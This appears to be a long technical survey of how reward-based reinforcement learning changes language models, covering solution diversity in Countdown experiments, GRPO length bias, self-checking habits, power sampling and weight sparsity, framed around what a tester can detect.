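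Sparsity could also help distinguish reward training from imitation. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the same 32B model on examples, the changes were much denser and continued throughout the response, though they were also larger near the start. A small share of changed tokens is therefore better evidence of reinforcement learning than a peak at the start. But a model that imitates its own correct answers might change as sparsely as one trained on rewards, since both learn from text they already tend to write.

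### Countdown and its lost entrances

For most mathematics problems, nobody can list every solution, so a tester can't tell which ones a model has lost. Zhou and Li therefore used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, because a program can list all the solutions. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, both 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 work. These two solutions share an entrance, which Zhou and Li define as the first number and operation, here "4 ×". A third solution, (9 − 5) × 7 − 4, has the entrance "9 −".

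They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and also examined a public GRPO run that started from the instruction-tuned version. Solution coverage is the share of all valid solutions that appear in 320 samples, averaged over problems. All figures are percentages:

| Run | Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Base model | 0.1 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
| PPO | Step 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
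| PPO | Step 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |
| GRPO | Step 25 | 12.1 | 75.0 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | Step 450 | 42.9 | 62.1 | 26.8 |

In the PPO run, coverage fell by two thirds between steps 50 and 275. Part of the fall came from 33 problems that the model stopped solving, but coverage also fell from 56% to 29% on the 58 problems it solved at both checkpoints.

The final model, however, still covers slightly more solutions than the base model and beats it at pass@256. The base model rarely produced an answer in a valid format, so early training revealed variety that later training removed. A tester would need the intermediate checkpoints to see the decline.

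To locate the decline within a response, Zhou and Li scored valid solutions written by their solver. Between steps 25 and 275 of the PPO run, log-probability fell by 4.50 per token up to the first operation and by 0.28 per token afterwards, a 16-fold difference. For GRPO, between steps 25 and 450, the figures were 8.08 and 0.71, an 11-fold difference. Both comparisons start from an early checkpoint rather than the base model.

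The ratios overstate how one-sided the effect is, because the entrance is only about two tokens long. In the PPO run, the entrance accounts for about three quarters of the total fall over the whole solution. The solver's text was also unnatural for the model from the start. At the position with the largest change, the typical probability was already about 1 in 5,000 at step 25, and it fell to about 1 in 10 million. Some of this fall could reflect the model becoming less likely to use the solver's format, and a drop between such small probabilities would barely affect what the model writes.

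A second experiment gives more direct evidence. Zhou and Li chose up to two entrances per problem and measured how often the model solved the problem through each one. At step 275, the rate was 1.8% when the model started freely and 21.2% when they supplied the first number and operation. With the same help at step 50, the rate was only 11.3%. So the model became better at finishing these solutions while starting fewer of them.

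The recovery was strongest for entrances the model had recently abandoned. There were 28 entrances that the model used at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275. When given one of these, the model reached a valid solution through it 53% of the time. In a larger set of 276 unused entrances, the rate was 8.7%. The phrase "open inside" in the paper's title therefore describes routes the model once used better than routes it rarely or never used.

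### Mixing in an earlier checkpoint

Restoring the model's early choices might recover some variety if the later part of a solution still works. Zhou and Li replaced the weights in layers 20 to 28 of the final PPO model with the average of their values at steps 50 and 275. On 100 problems with 64 samples each, coverage rose from 11.1% to 15.2%. Pass@1 went from 27.8% to 30.5%, but the confidence interval for that change includes zero.

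Taking half the samples from each checkpoint raised coverage further, to 21.1%, but lowered pass@1 to 16.1%. Asking the final model for a different method raised coverage to only 12.5%. Zhou and Li conclude that changes in prompting and sampling can't recover much of what training removed.

Their sampling tests make this conclusion look too strong. The standard setting used a top-p of 0.9, which can exclude rare openings. Sampling from all tokens raised coverage from 10.8% to 13.8%, while pass@1 fell only from 28.4% to 27.7%. At a temperature of 2, with very improbable tokens removed, coverage reached 19.4% and pass@1 was 23.8%. These tests used 320 samples on all 150 problems, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for the mixed weights. But they suggest the final model still gave some of the missing routes a small probability, which the usual sampling settings hid.

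### From Countdown to longer problems

On ordinary mathematics, Zhou and Li used the first complete calculation as a substitute for the entrance. Averaged over six benchmarks, the entropy of this choice fell from 1.06 in a 7B Qwen base model to 0.74 in its SimpleRL version, and from 1.21 to 0.71 in the 14B pair. Token probabilities again changed more before the first calculation than after it, but the difference was at most a few tenths of a unit of log-probability per token and was spread over a broad early phase with no sudden jump. The factors of 11 and 16 from Countdown therefore can't be assumed to hold here.

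The important choice may also come later in the response. In Lee and colleagues' angle-bisector problem, all six solutions began with the same theorem and differed only near the end. A test that compared only first steps would have found no variety on this problem, before or after training.

Reward training doesn't always narrow the opening this much. In Olmo 3, first-calculation entropy was 1.19 after supervised fine-tuning, 1.27 after DPO and 1.14 after RLVR, while pass@1 rose from 44.7% to 61.3% over the three stages. Zhou and Li attribute this to the staged training. They did not include the Olmo base model, so these figures don't measure how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed.

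Imitating a narrow set of examples can produce a similarly narrow choice of openings. When Zhou and Li fine-tuned the instruction-tuned 3B model on one Countdown solution per problem, it used 60% of the available entrances, close to the final GRPO model's 57%. With four solutions per problem, it used about 83% to 86%. The model trained on one solution per problem was right on only 12% of attempts, so it had fewer correct answers in which to show variety.

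### What diversity-preserving methods might do to the pattern

Meng and colleagues measured the effect of clip-higher directly by comparing two DAPO versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one with the raised clipping limit and one with the standard limit. Training with the raised limit changed more tokens, including more that the base model had been sure about, but the largest changes were less extreme. In both versions, average divergence peaked at the start of the response and rose by a smaller amount at the end, but the peak was lower with the raised limit. The model trained with the raised limit also had higher final entropy.

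A method that preserved the proportions of correct answers perfectly would still change particular tokens. Dymetman's filtered model, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed, shows which ones. If h is the text so far and v is a possible next token, then

new probability of v = old probability of v × P(correct | h, v) / P(correct | h)

Here P(correct) is the base model's chance of finishing with a correct answer. A token becomes more likely only if choosing it raises that chance.

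Suppose in the cookie example the base model succeeds 30% of the time after "Before" or "Since" and 40% of the time after "Let". The filtered model's probabilities for the three words would be 0.44, 0.47 and 0.09, a divergence of only 0.003 from the base model. At the arithmetic step, if the wrong digit always leads to a wrong answer, the probability of the right digit rises from 0.90 to 1, a divergence of 0.04. The arithmetic step therefore changes more than the choice of word, the reverse of the earlier table. An ideal method would shift the largest changes from choices between working routes to the places where solutions go wrong, and a token-by-token comparison could still detect that the model had been selected for correctness.

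Training with a KL penalty towards the base model has a softened version of the same optimum, as does reward-proportional sampling with the base model as a prior and no length normalisation. In practice both often fail to reach it, so we expect a mixture of the two patterns. Pass@k training reweights whole prompts, so its changes should fall in much the same places but be smaller on easy prompts.

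The effects of methods that act on individual tokens are harder to predict. Covariance clipping protects a tiny share of tokens, and if these include the forks, the peak at the start should shrink. An entropy bonus applies to every token, and Wang and colleagues argue that it disturbs the majority, which the model predicts confidently. If so, the changes would be denser. A reward for textual variety should add changes wherever the model can reword a sentence. Either the bonus or the reward could return average entropy to the base model's level while the first steps remained narrow.

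To settle the question, we could train copies of one base model on the same Countdown problems, using plain GRPO, each of these methods, or imitation. We would repeat each run with several seeds and compare the models at equal accuracy. The comparison should score text from both the base and trained models, because routes eliminated by training no longer appear in the trained model's answers. The solver could then distinguish choices between working routes from choices that make the target unreachable. If a method changed only the second kind, it would have preserved variety and left evidence of selection for correctness. If average entropy recovered but the model still started down only a few routes, the method would have restored entropy in the wrong part of the response.

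## Response length and self-checking

Reward training can also change habits that affect a whole response, such as how long it is and how often the model checks a result or abandons an approach. Most diversity-preserving methods act on differences between answers, so a habit that all the answers share could remain. The few available measurements partly support this. But length and self-checking are weak evidence of reward training, because models also learn both by imitation and reward training sometimes reduces them.

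### Why a reward for correct answers can favour checking

A right-or-wrong reward doesn't penalise extra tokens, so training reinforces any habit that makes a correct answer more likely. Suppose a model's first attempt at a problem is right 60% of the time, and the model adds a check to 10% of its answers. The check repairs half of the wrong attempts and spoils 3% of the right ones. Answers with a check are then right 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the others. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so when a checked answer is right, the words that begin the check are reinforced along with the rest, and checking becomes more common.

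The benefit shrinks as first attempts improve. When first attempts are right 95% of the time, the same check lowers accuracy by about a third of a percentage point. Reward training can therefore increase checking at first and reduce it later, and the starting model's skill at the task affects which change a tester sees.

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a formal result on backtracking, which means abandoning a failed step and returning to an earlier one. A model trained with an outcome reward and a length penalty learns to backtrack consistently in finite time, while supervised fine-tuning on the shortest correct paths teaches no backtracking, because those paths contain no mistakes to retreat from. Demonstrations that include mistakes and corrections could still teach it, so backtracking doesn't prove that a model was trained with a reward.

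### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case of length growth is R1-Zero, a model from January 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained directly from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), there was no supervised stage beforehand, and the rewards covered only correctness and format. Responses grew steadily longer during training, and many readers took this, along with remarks such as "wait", as a sign that the model had discovered self-reflection.

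Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, compared R1-Zero with its base model on 500 problems from the MATH dataset. The average correct response grew from 621 characters to 4,965, and the average wrong one from 1,039 to 8,206. Self-reflection was more frequent in R1-Zero, but the base model already wrote "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" in some of its answers.

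Reflection was also a poor predictor of accuracy. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each question on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, then compared the responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of these questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. This doesn't show that reflection is useless, since the model may reflect more often when an attempt is already going badly.

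R1-Zero's output also mixed languages and was hard to read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how R1-Zero's successor, R1, was trained by alternating supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which included a reward for keeping to one language. A developer can thus remove an obvious mark by rewarding its absence. R1 also learned its reasoning style partly by imitation, which makes it harder to use as an example of what rewards do.

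### The length bias in GRPO

Some of the growth in length comes from the way GRPO averages its loss. It averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over the group, so the weight on each token is

advantage / length of the response

Suppose half of a group is correct, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. One wrong answer has 200 tokens and another has 1,000. Dividing by length gives each token a weight of −0.005 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. The update therefore discourages the short mistake five times as strongly per token, and the model's mistakes tend to get longer. For correct answers of the same lengths, the weights are +0.005 and +0.001, which favours the shorter one.

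Liu and colleagues correct this in Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") by dividing by a constant, such as the maximum response length, instead of the actual length. With a constant of 1,000, every token in both wrong answers has a weight of −0.0005. This is half the longer answer's previous weight because Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the group's standard deviation. Without that division, a lone correct answer in a group of eight has an advantage of 0.875 instead of 2.65. But routes A, B and C in the three-route example still receive equal credit whenever they succeed, so the correction doesn't stop the drift towards the most common route.

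When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen base model, responses initially grew longer with both algorithms as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward had levelled off, while Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter on the test benchmarks. So the bias seems to explain the later growth better than the earlier growth. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the mechanism with a different method. Training on both correct and wrong responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone.

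It is less clear how much the bias contributed to the growth in R1-Zero's response length. Advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, so the pull towards short correct answers and the pull towards long wrong ones can offset each other in the overall average. The bias should mainly widen the length gap between wrong and correct answers. In R1-Zero, both grew about eightfold, and wrong answers were about 1.7 times as long as correct ones before and after training. This suggests that most of the growth had another cause, but the evidence is weak because the questions R1-Zero still gets wrong are probably harder than those the base model failed, and the averages exclude responses that hit the length limit.

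PPO implementations can have the same bias as GRPO. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO, and all of them divided the loss by response length even though the PPO formula doesn't. The five included the code for SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, so the growth in response length in those two projects can't be attributed to the reward alone.

### Habits that the starting model already had

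Reward training can only amplify a habit that appears in the model's samples. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* by training two 3-billion-parameter base models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2, on the Countdown number game with the same PPO setup. Both models started at a similarly low level. Qwen's responses became much longer around step 30, and it reached about 60% accuracy, while Llama reached only 30%.

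They used a language model to count four behaviours in the text:

- verification, or checking an intermediate result;
- backtracking, or dropping an approach after noticing an error;
- subgoal setting, or dividing the problem into steps;
- backward chaining, or working back from the target.

Before reward training, Qwen showed more of all four behaviours than Llama did. A 70-billion-parameter Llama showed more than the small one, but its backtracking was limited. During training, verification and backtracking increased in Qwen as its accuracy rose, whereas Llama showed little of either throughout.

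Gandhi and colleagues then primed the models by fine-tuning them on a small set of Countdown solutions written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama primed with backtracking examples improved about as much as Qwen during the reward training that followed. It did equally well when all the examples reached wrong answers but contained the right behaviours. When the examples contained only placeholder text of the same length, accuracy stayed at about 30–35%, so extra length didn't help without the behaviours.

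Reward training amplified only some of the behaviours the models had learned from priming. When the priming examples included all four behaviours, backtracking and verification increased but subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. When the examples paired backtracking with only one of the two that had declined, that behaviour persisted. Which behaviours grow therefore depends on what else the model can do, as well as on the reward.

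The results come from two small models and one game, but they show how a tester could go wrong. Llama without priming barely showed the supposed mark even after reward training, and Qwen showed it before reward training began. Late in training, Qwen also stopped announcing its checks ("8*35 is 280 which is too high") and tried one combination after another. A tester counting checking phrases would have recorded a decline even though the model was still searching.

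### Moves gained by imitation and lost under reward training

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, tracked such habits through separate stages of training. They took a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuned it further on logic-puzzle solutions from a DeepSeek reasoning model, then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. One run used only the puzzle reward, and another added a bonus for unusual correct solutions. Neither stage included mathematics problems.

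To count reasoning moves, they divided each response into passages and trained a small classifier to assign one of nine labels, such as computing, checking, hypothesising or backtracking. The classifier agreed fairly well with the language models that had labelled its training data. The table gives averages per response on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems. "Longest run" is the largest number of consecutive passages spent on setting up, computing or checking, and pass@32 is in percent:

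| Stage | Hypotheses | Backtracks | Check–compute–check | Longest run | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.4 | 16 |
| Imitation of puzzle solutions | 2.02 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 3.2 | 23 |
| Then ordinary reward training | 0.59 | 0.08 | 1.40 | 6.6 | 29 |
| Or reward training with the bonus | 1.20 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 4.1 | 36 |

Imitation introduced the hypotheses and backtracks. On puzzles, backtracks made up 11% of the student's moves, compared with 3% of its teacher's. Ordinary reward training then cut backtracks on the mathematics problems by 80% and hypotheses by 70%, while checks rose from 4.0 to 5.6 per response. A single measure of "self-correction" that combined checks and backtracks would have hidden these opposite changes.

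On the training puzzles, hypotheses and backtracks fell by 95–98% within 20 steps as accuracy rose. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that once the model usually chooses a workable approach, exploring alternatives adds length but seldom changes the outcome. This matches the checking example above, where checking is no longer worthwhile once first attempts are nearly always right.

Reinforcement learning can also change these behaviours while barely changing their averages. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) compared models on 80 physics problems with 100 attempts each. Average response length was 7,148 tokens before reinforcement learning and 7,136 afterwards, and the overall backtracking rate barely changed. But the trained model wrote longer responses when it succeeded and backtracked less when it failed. The starting model already reasoned at length,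 which probably explains why this training didn't produce the growth seen in R1-Zero.

### What diversity-preserving methods leave in place

In the checking example, a method that only removed the wrong answers and kept the proportions of the correct ones would leave almost no mark, raising the share of answers with a check from 10% to about 13%. But a model usually can't predict which of its attempts will fail. If training can change only how often the model adds a check, the optimum under a KL penalty depends on β. About 14% of answers would contain a check at β = 0.5, and practically all would at β = 0.01, where the gain in success rate is 18 times β. This case seems closer to how checking works than one where only the wrong answers are removed, so we expect the mark to survive the weak penalties that developers typically use.

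Pass@k training should shift the mark towards harder problems, because it gives them more weight. FlowRL's length normalisation adds a separate preference for long correct answers. A reward for differences between answers gives the model no incentive to drop a check that every answer contains. If only a few answers contain a check, the reward could make checks more common.

The bonus in the puzzle experiment provides the most direct test. For each correct response, Maniparambil and colleagues took the 100 tokens that were least likely under the model from the imitation stage and averaged how improbable they were. Responses above the average for correct answers to the same puzzle received a little extra reward, and those below it lost some. With the bonus, backtracks returned to exactly their level before reward training, and hypotheses fell to about 60% of their level before it. But the model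 kept about half of the increase in check–compute–check sequences and 28% of the increase in the longest run.

Compared with the imitation stage, this diversity reward erased one mark, weakened others and left some in place. Every count in the table is still much higher than in the original starting model, mostly because of imitation. These figures come from one run of each kind on one starting model.

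The bonus improved pass@32, but restored backtracking may not be the main reason. On the 16 problems that only this model solved, just 3 of its 24 correct responses contained one of the patterns Maniparambil and colleagues looked for, in which a model proposes a hypothesis and then abandons it. The 36% figure also comes from the checkpoint that did best in mathematics, which may make the method look better than it is.

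Some evidence on length comes from outside mathematics. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict how people choose between gambles, using the corrected Dr. GRPO objective, clip-higher and a very small KL penalty. None of these prevented responses from growing during the first pass through the data, after which they levelled off at between 500 and 650 tokens. The 1,024-token cap on responses may have helped to limit the growth.

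Responses also grew longer in the failed DIVER and Clip-Cov runs described earlier, so a method designed to promote variety does not necessarily restore the original length.

### Length penalties

A developer who wants shorter responses can penalise each token. This differs from Dr. GRPO, which removes an accidental length bias but still lets responses grow when the extra reasoning helps. Suppose a check uses 300 tokens and the penalty is 0.1 units of reward per 1,000 tokens, so each check lowers the reward by 0.03. If first attempts are right 60% of the time, a check adds 0.18 to the success rate and remains worthwhile. If they are right 90% of the time, it adds only 0.023, so the model gets more reward without it. A moderate penalty should therefore remove checks from easy problems first and leave them on hard ones. In that case, a short average response wouldn't rule out reward training,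 and a tester would need to compare lengths at several levels of difficulty.

GRPO can magnify this penalty just as it magnifies DIVER's bonus. *EFRame* (2025) points out that when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, length alone determines the advantages. Suppose eight wrong answers differ only in length, with one at 900 tokens and the rest at 1,000. With the same penalty, the shortest answer earns only 0.01 more reward than the others, but dividing by the standard deviation turns this into an advantage of +2.65, as much as a lone correct answer would get in a group of eight with no length penalty. On problems the model can't yet solve, it would learn to make shorter attempts. Without the division, the advantage would be less than 0.01.

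A length penalty can also nearly eliminate a longer route when the KL penalty is weak, as in the earlier example with route B. The developer would then hide the increase in length but make the answers more alike.

### How specific the marks are

Long, self-checking responses don't show that a model was trained with rewards, because a model can learn to write them by imitation. The puzzle experiment shows this most clearly, since nearly all the backtracking came from copying a teacher. Developers can also teach backtracking without a teacher's outputs, by using ordinary supervised fine-tuning on constructed examples. *LogicTrack* (2026) describes how to build about 6,000 such examples by placing a wrong step before its correction, with a special token between them to mark the backtracking.

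Imitation doesn't always transfer the whole style. In the quantum field theory experiments, the model trained on demonstrations wrote the longest responses, averaging 8,361 tokens, but it backtracked less than the starting model on both correct and wrong attempts. It probably copied the verbosity of its examples. Long responses with little backtracking might suggest imitation, although ordinary reward training produced a similar combination in the puzzle experiment.

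Pretraining can supply the same habits. Gandhi and colleagues found that checking and backtracking were infrequent in 200,000 documents from two mathematical web collections. They selected documents rich in these behaviours, rewrote them as questions with worked reasoning, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this text, a tiny amount by the standards of pretraining. After reward training, this model did about as well as Qwen, while a control model trained on documents without the behaviours improved little. A base model trained on web data that includes the outputs of reasoning models could acquire the habits without anyone intending it.

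The phrases a model uses for self-reflection may depend more on its family than on its training. Liu and colleagues counted such phrases in 40,000 responses from each of several base models. Qwen2.5 models tended to use phrases such as "double-check" and "re-evaluate", Llama models often wrote "think again", and the DeepSeek models never used "re-evaluate" or "verify again". Phrase counts also produce false positives. One response used "and check again" in an instruction to increase a number during an ordinary search, so Liu and colleagues counted a response only if a language model also detected self-reflection in it.

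Length is not specific to verifiable rewards either. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability of LLM-Generated Texts*, Xu and Zubiaga (2025) found that training Llama-7B models with a reward model based on preferences between responses also made outputs longer, more repetitive, less varied and easier for detectors to recognise as machine-written. A tester who found long, similar responses couldn't tell from this alone which kind of reward the developer had used.

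A more specific test might check whether the written reasoning affects the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) scored this effect during reward training. When the model had not first learned from expert examples, the score fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 and stayed low. When it had first learned from 64 or 512 examples, the score reached about 0.4 by the end of training. Reasoning that has little effect on the answer might therefore indicate training on outcomes alone. But the score was already low before reward training began, so a tester would again need the earlier model to tell whether it had fallen.

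## What can be told without the original model

Most of the tests so far compare a reward-trained model with an earlier version of itself. A tester outside the company that trained the model often has only the finished version, and sometimes only the text it writes. They can show that the model's answers are narrow, but will usually struggle to show that reinforcement learning narrowed them. Having the weights of both the earlier and finished versions helps less than one might hope. An auditor who can plant signals in the data before training avoids some of these difficulties.

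### Levels of access

Each row below adds to the access in the row above it:

| Access | What a tester can measure | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Text sampled from the finished model | Similarity of repeated answers, number of approaches, length, self-checking, pass@k for this model alone, Min-kNN Distance on suspected training prompts | Entropy, except roughly and from many samples |
| Its token probabilities | Next-token entropy, Self-Critique and, if the tester can supply the text, perplexity and planted signals | Any change that training caused |
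| The checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning | The crossover, falls in variety or entropy, token-by-token differences, log-ratios | How the weights moved |
| The weights of both models | The share of weights that changed, and the size and direction of the changes | The reward and the training prompts, except by inference |

Real cases don't always fit this order. A company might fine-tune a public base model and offer the result only through an interface. The tester then has the reference model's weights but only text from the finished model.

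Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, note that OpenAI's Chat Completions interface and Google's Gemini interface can return token probabilities, but that availability differs between providers and model versions and could become more restricted. If an interface returns only the final answer and not the model's reasoning, a tester can't count self-checks or compare solution routes.

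### Which earlier model?

Olmo 3 is useful here because its developers released a checkpoint after every stage of post-training. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 of its checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from school mathematics to creative writing. Think models reason at length before they answer, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in diversity at each stage, measured by the average distance between embeddings of answers to the same prompt. The base model's diversity is set at 100:

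| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

A tester who compared the finished Instruct model with the base model would find a 66% loss of diversity and might well blame reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning accounts for only 5 of those 66 percentage points, and the loss relative to the DPO checkpoint is about 13%. The finished Think model is 62% less diverse than the base model but about 12% more diverse than the DPO checkpoint.

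In the Instruct row, supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model's fine-tuned checkpoint, not from the base model. Diversity had already fallen to 38 at that checkpoint, and the Instruct fine-tuning raised it to 62.

Reinforcement learning also had some large effects that the averages don't show. On GSM8K, the school mathematics set, the final stage of Instruct training removed 37% of the base model's diversity.

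The 93% figure for RL-Zero is weaker evidence than it appears that reinforcement learning is harmless. On GSM8K, the six RL-Zero models scored between 50% and 61% when always choosing the most probable token, and the base model scored 56%. If training barely changed accuracy, we wouldn't expect it to change diversity much. Some of the six were trained with rewards for code or instruction following, but even the best gained only about five points. The type of reward made some difference, since the model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity and those rewarded for code kept 88%.

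These figures cover only final answers, not the reasoning before them. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, which probably understates the base model's diversity because its recommended setting is 1.0. The Think and Instruct models differ in several ways at once. The table therefore shows where diversity was lost in this one family, but not how much each method removes in general.

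### Marks visible in text alone

A tester can check whether extra samples are useful without a reference model. Majority voting takes the most common of several answers, and it helps most when a model's mistakes are spread across different wrong answers. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers added 24 points for the base model, 22 to 26 for the RL-Zero models and 0.4 for the finished Think model. The Think model already scored 93%, so it had little room to improve.

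A fairer comparison uses algebra problems on which two models were each right about 49% of the time. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics, but only 7 for a Think model whose reasoning Karouzos and colleagues had suppressed. The test correctly identified the Think model as narrower, but most of that narrowness came from imitation.

Some marks are obvious enough to notice in a single model. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and sampled 16 responses to each AIME problem. The trained model produced 3.2 distinct openings on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model, and consistently began with "Alright, I have this problem". It wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model.

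Even a mark this obvious can appear without reward training. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model begin its responses with "Alright", without other help, its accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 13.2%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 19.3%, so the opening word alone produced about a third of that gain. A provider could therefore give a base model both the stock opening and some of the accuracy that usually comes with it by fixing the first word of every response.

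### Sharpened sampling from a base model

A sampling method can also imitate reward training more thoroughly. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sampled from a base model's power distribution, in which a response's probability is proportional to its original probability raised to a power α. They used α = 4, without training or a reward.

In the three-route example, suppose each route is a single response and the wrong answers are 74 different responses, each with probability 0.01. Raising every probability to the fourth power and rescaling gives route A 99.6%, route B 0.4% and the wrong answers together less than 0.1%. The resulting distribution is narrower than the policy that ordinary reward training produced, and a tester who saw only the text could easily mistake it for the result of reward optimisation.

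The method works here only because the base model's most common answer is correct. If one wrong answer had a probability of 0.30, the power distribution would give it a probability of 0.83, whereas a reward for correctness would discourage it. Very consistent wrong answers are therefore a possible sign of sharpening, but a reward-trained model can also give them on problems outside its training set.

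Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose a response can begin with X, which has probability 0.4 and only one continuation, or with Y, which has probability 0.6 and three equally likely continuations. At α = 2, sampling at the equivalent temperature of 0.5 weights X by 0.4² and Y by 0.6², so it produces Y 69% of the time. Power sampling weights X by 0.4² and Y by three times 0.2², so it produces X 57% of the time. Power sampling favours openings that lead to at least one very likely complete response.

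Computing the power distribution exactly would require a sum over all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate it. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version by comparing the two versions' sharpened probabilities, corrected for how likely the model is to propose each. It repeats this ten times before the next block. In total, this generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

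The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and science (GPQA):

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Lowering the base model's temperature closes two thirds of its gap to GRPO on MATH500, and power sampling closes 87%. Average response length is also similar, at 600 tokens for the base model, 679 for power sampling and 671 for GRPO.

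The two methods still differed when sampled repeatedly. Power sampling had a higher pass@k than GRPO at every k above 1 and matched the base model at large k. This is a little surprising, because the exact power distribution should be much narrower than the base model. The variety may remain because ten rewrites per block leave each response close to its own first draft. If so, a more accurate sampler would produce less variety.

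Zhang and colleagues found a larger gap between power sampling and reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, power sampling was about 10 to 11 points less accurate for each of three base models. On AIME, it did not consistently improve on always choosing the most probable token. Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline. Their ordinary samples already used a temperature of 0.6, and power sampling improved on them by 2 to 4 points on MATH-500. In Karan and Du's table, the improvement over low-temperature sampling is 5.8 points.

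Power sampling also raised the share of responses with no final answer on the long AIME problems from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition from 7% to 13%. So a tester could plausibly mistake sharpening for reward training on moderately difficult problems, but may be able to tell them apart on harder ones.

Finding where the text changes may not help much in telling sharpened sampling from reward training. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the power distribution departs from the base model mainly at a sparse set of high-entropy decision points, which is also roughly where ordinary reward training makes many of its changes. Speed is also becoming less of an obstacle to sharpened sampling, since *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy from a sampler that is 7 to 40 times faster. However, sharpened sampling doesn't alter the model, so if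 an interface returned the model's own token probabilities, they would still be the base model's. A tester might then notice that the text was much more predictable under those probabilities than ordinarily sampled text would be.

### What the weights add

A tester who has the weights of both the original and the trained model can measure the share that training left unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that this share was between 68.5% and 96.0% after reinforcement learning, which they define to include preference methods such as DPO, and between 6% and 15% after supervised fine-tuning. About 8,000 training steps left 86% of R1-Zero's weights unchanged.

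Rounding explains part of the difference. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of 0.00001 is lost when the weight is stored. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, tested this by raising the learning rate, which scales each update, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

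Learning rates also differed between the models that Mukherjee and colleagues compared. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) gives the rates for one 7-billion-parameter model as 0.00002 in supervised fine-tuning and 0.0000005 in reinforcement learning, a factor of 40. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) identifies the learning rate as the main control on sparsity, but reports that reinforcement learning becomes unstable above about 0.000005. Sparse updates may therefore be a sign of small training steps more than of training on rewards, although this instability gives developers a practical reason to keep the steps small in reinforcement learning.

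The learning rate probably doesn't fully explain why supervised fine-tuning moves the weights further than reinforcement learning does. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) used the same learning rate and amount of data for both methods, and supervised fine-tuning still moved the weights much further. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), the average update size was about 0.03 for reinforcement learning and 7.4 for supervised fine-tuning.

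The figures also depend on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001, which can miss real changes because neighbouring bfloat16 values near 0.001 are less than 0.00001 apart. Zhu and colleagues used a threshold relative to the size of each weight and found that 54% of weights were unchanged in DeepScaleR, a public reward-trained model. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Mukherjee and colleagues' fixed threshold and reported 77% for the same model.

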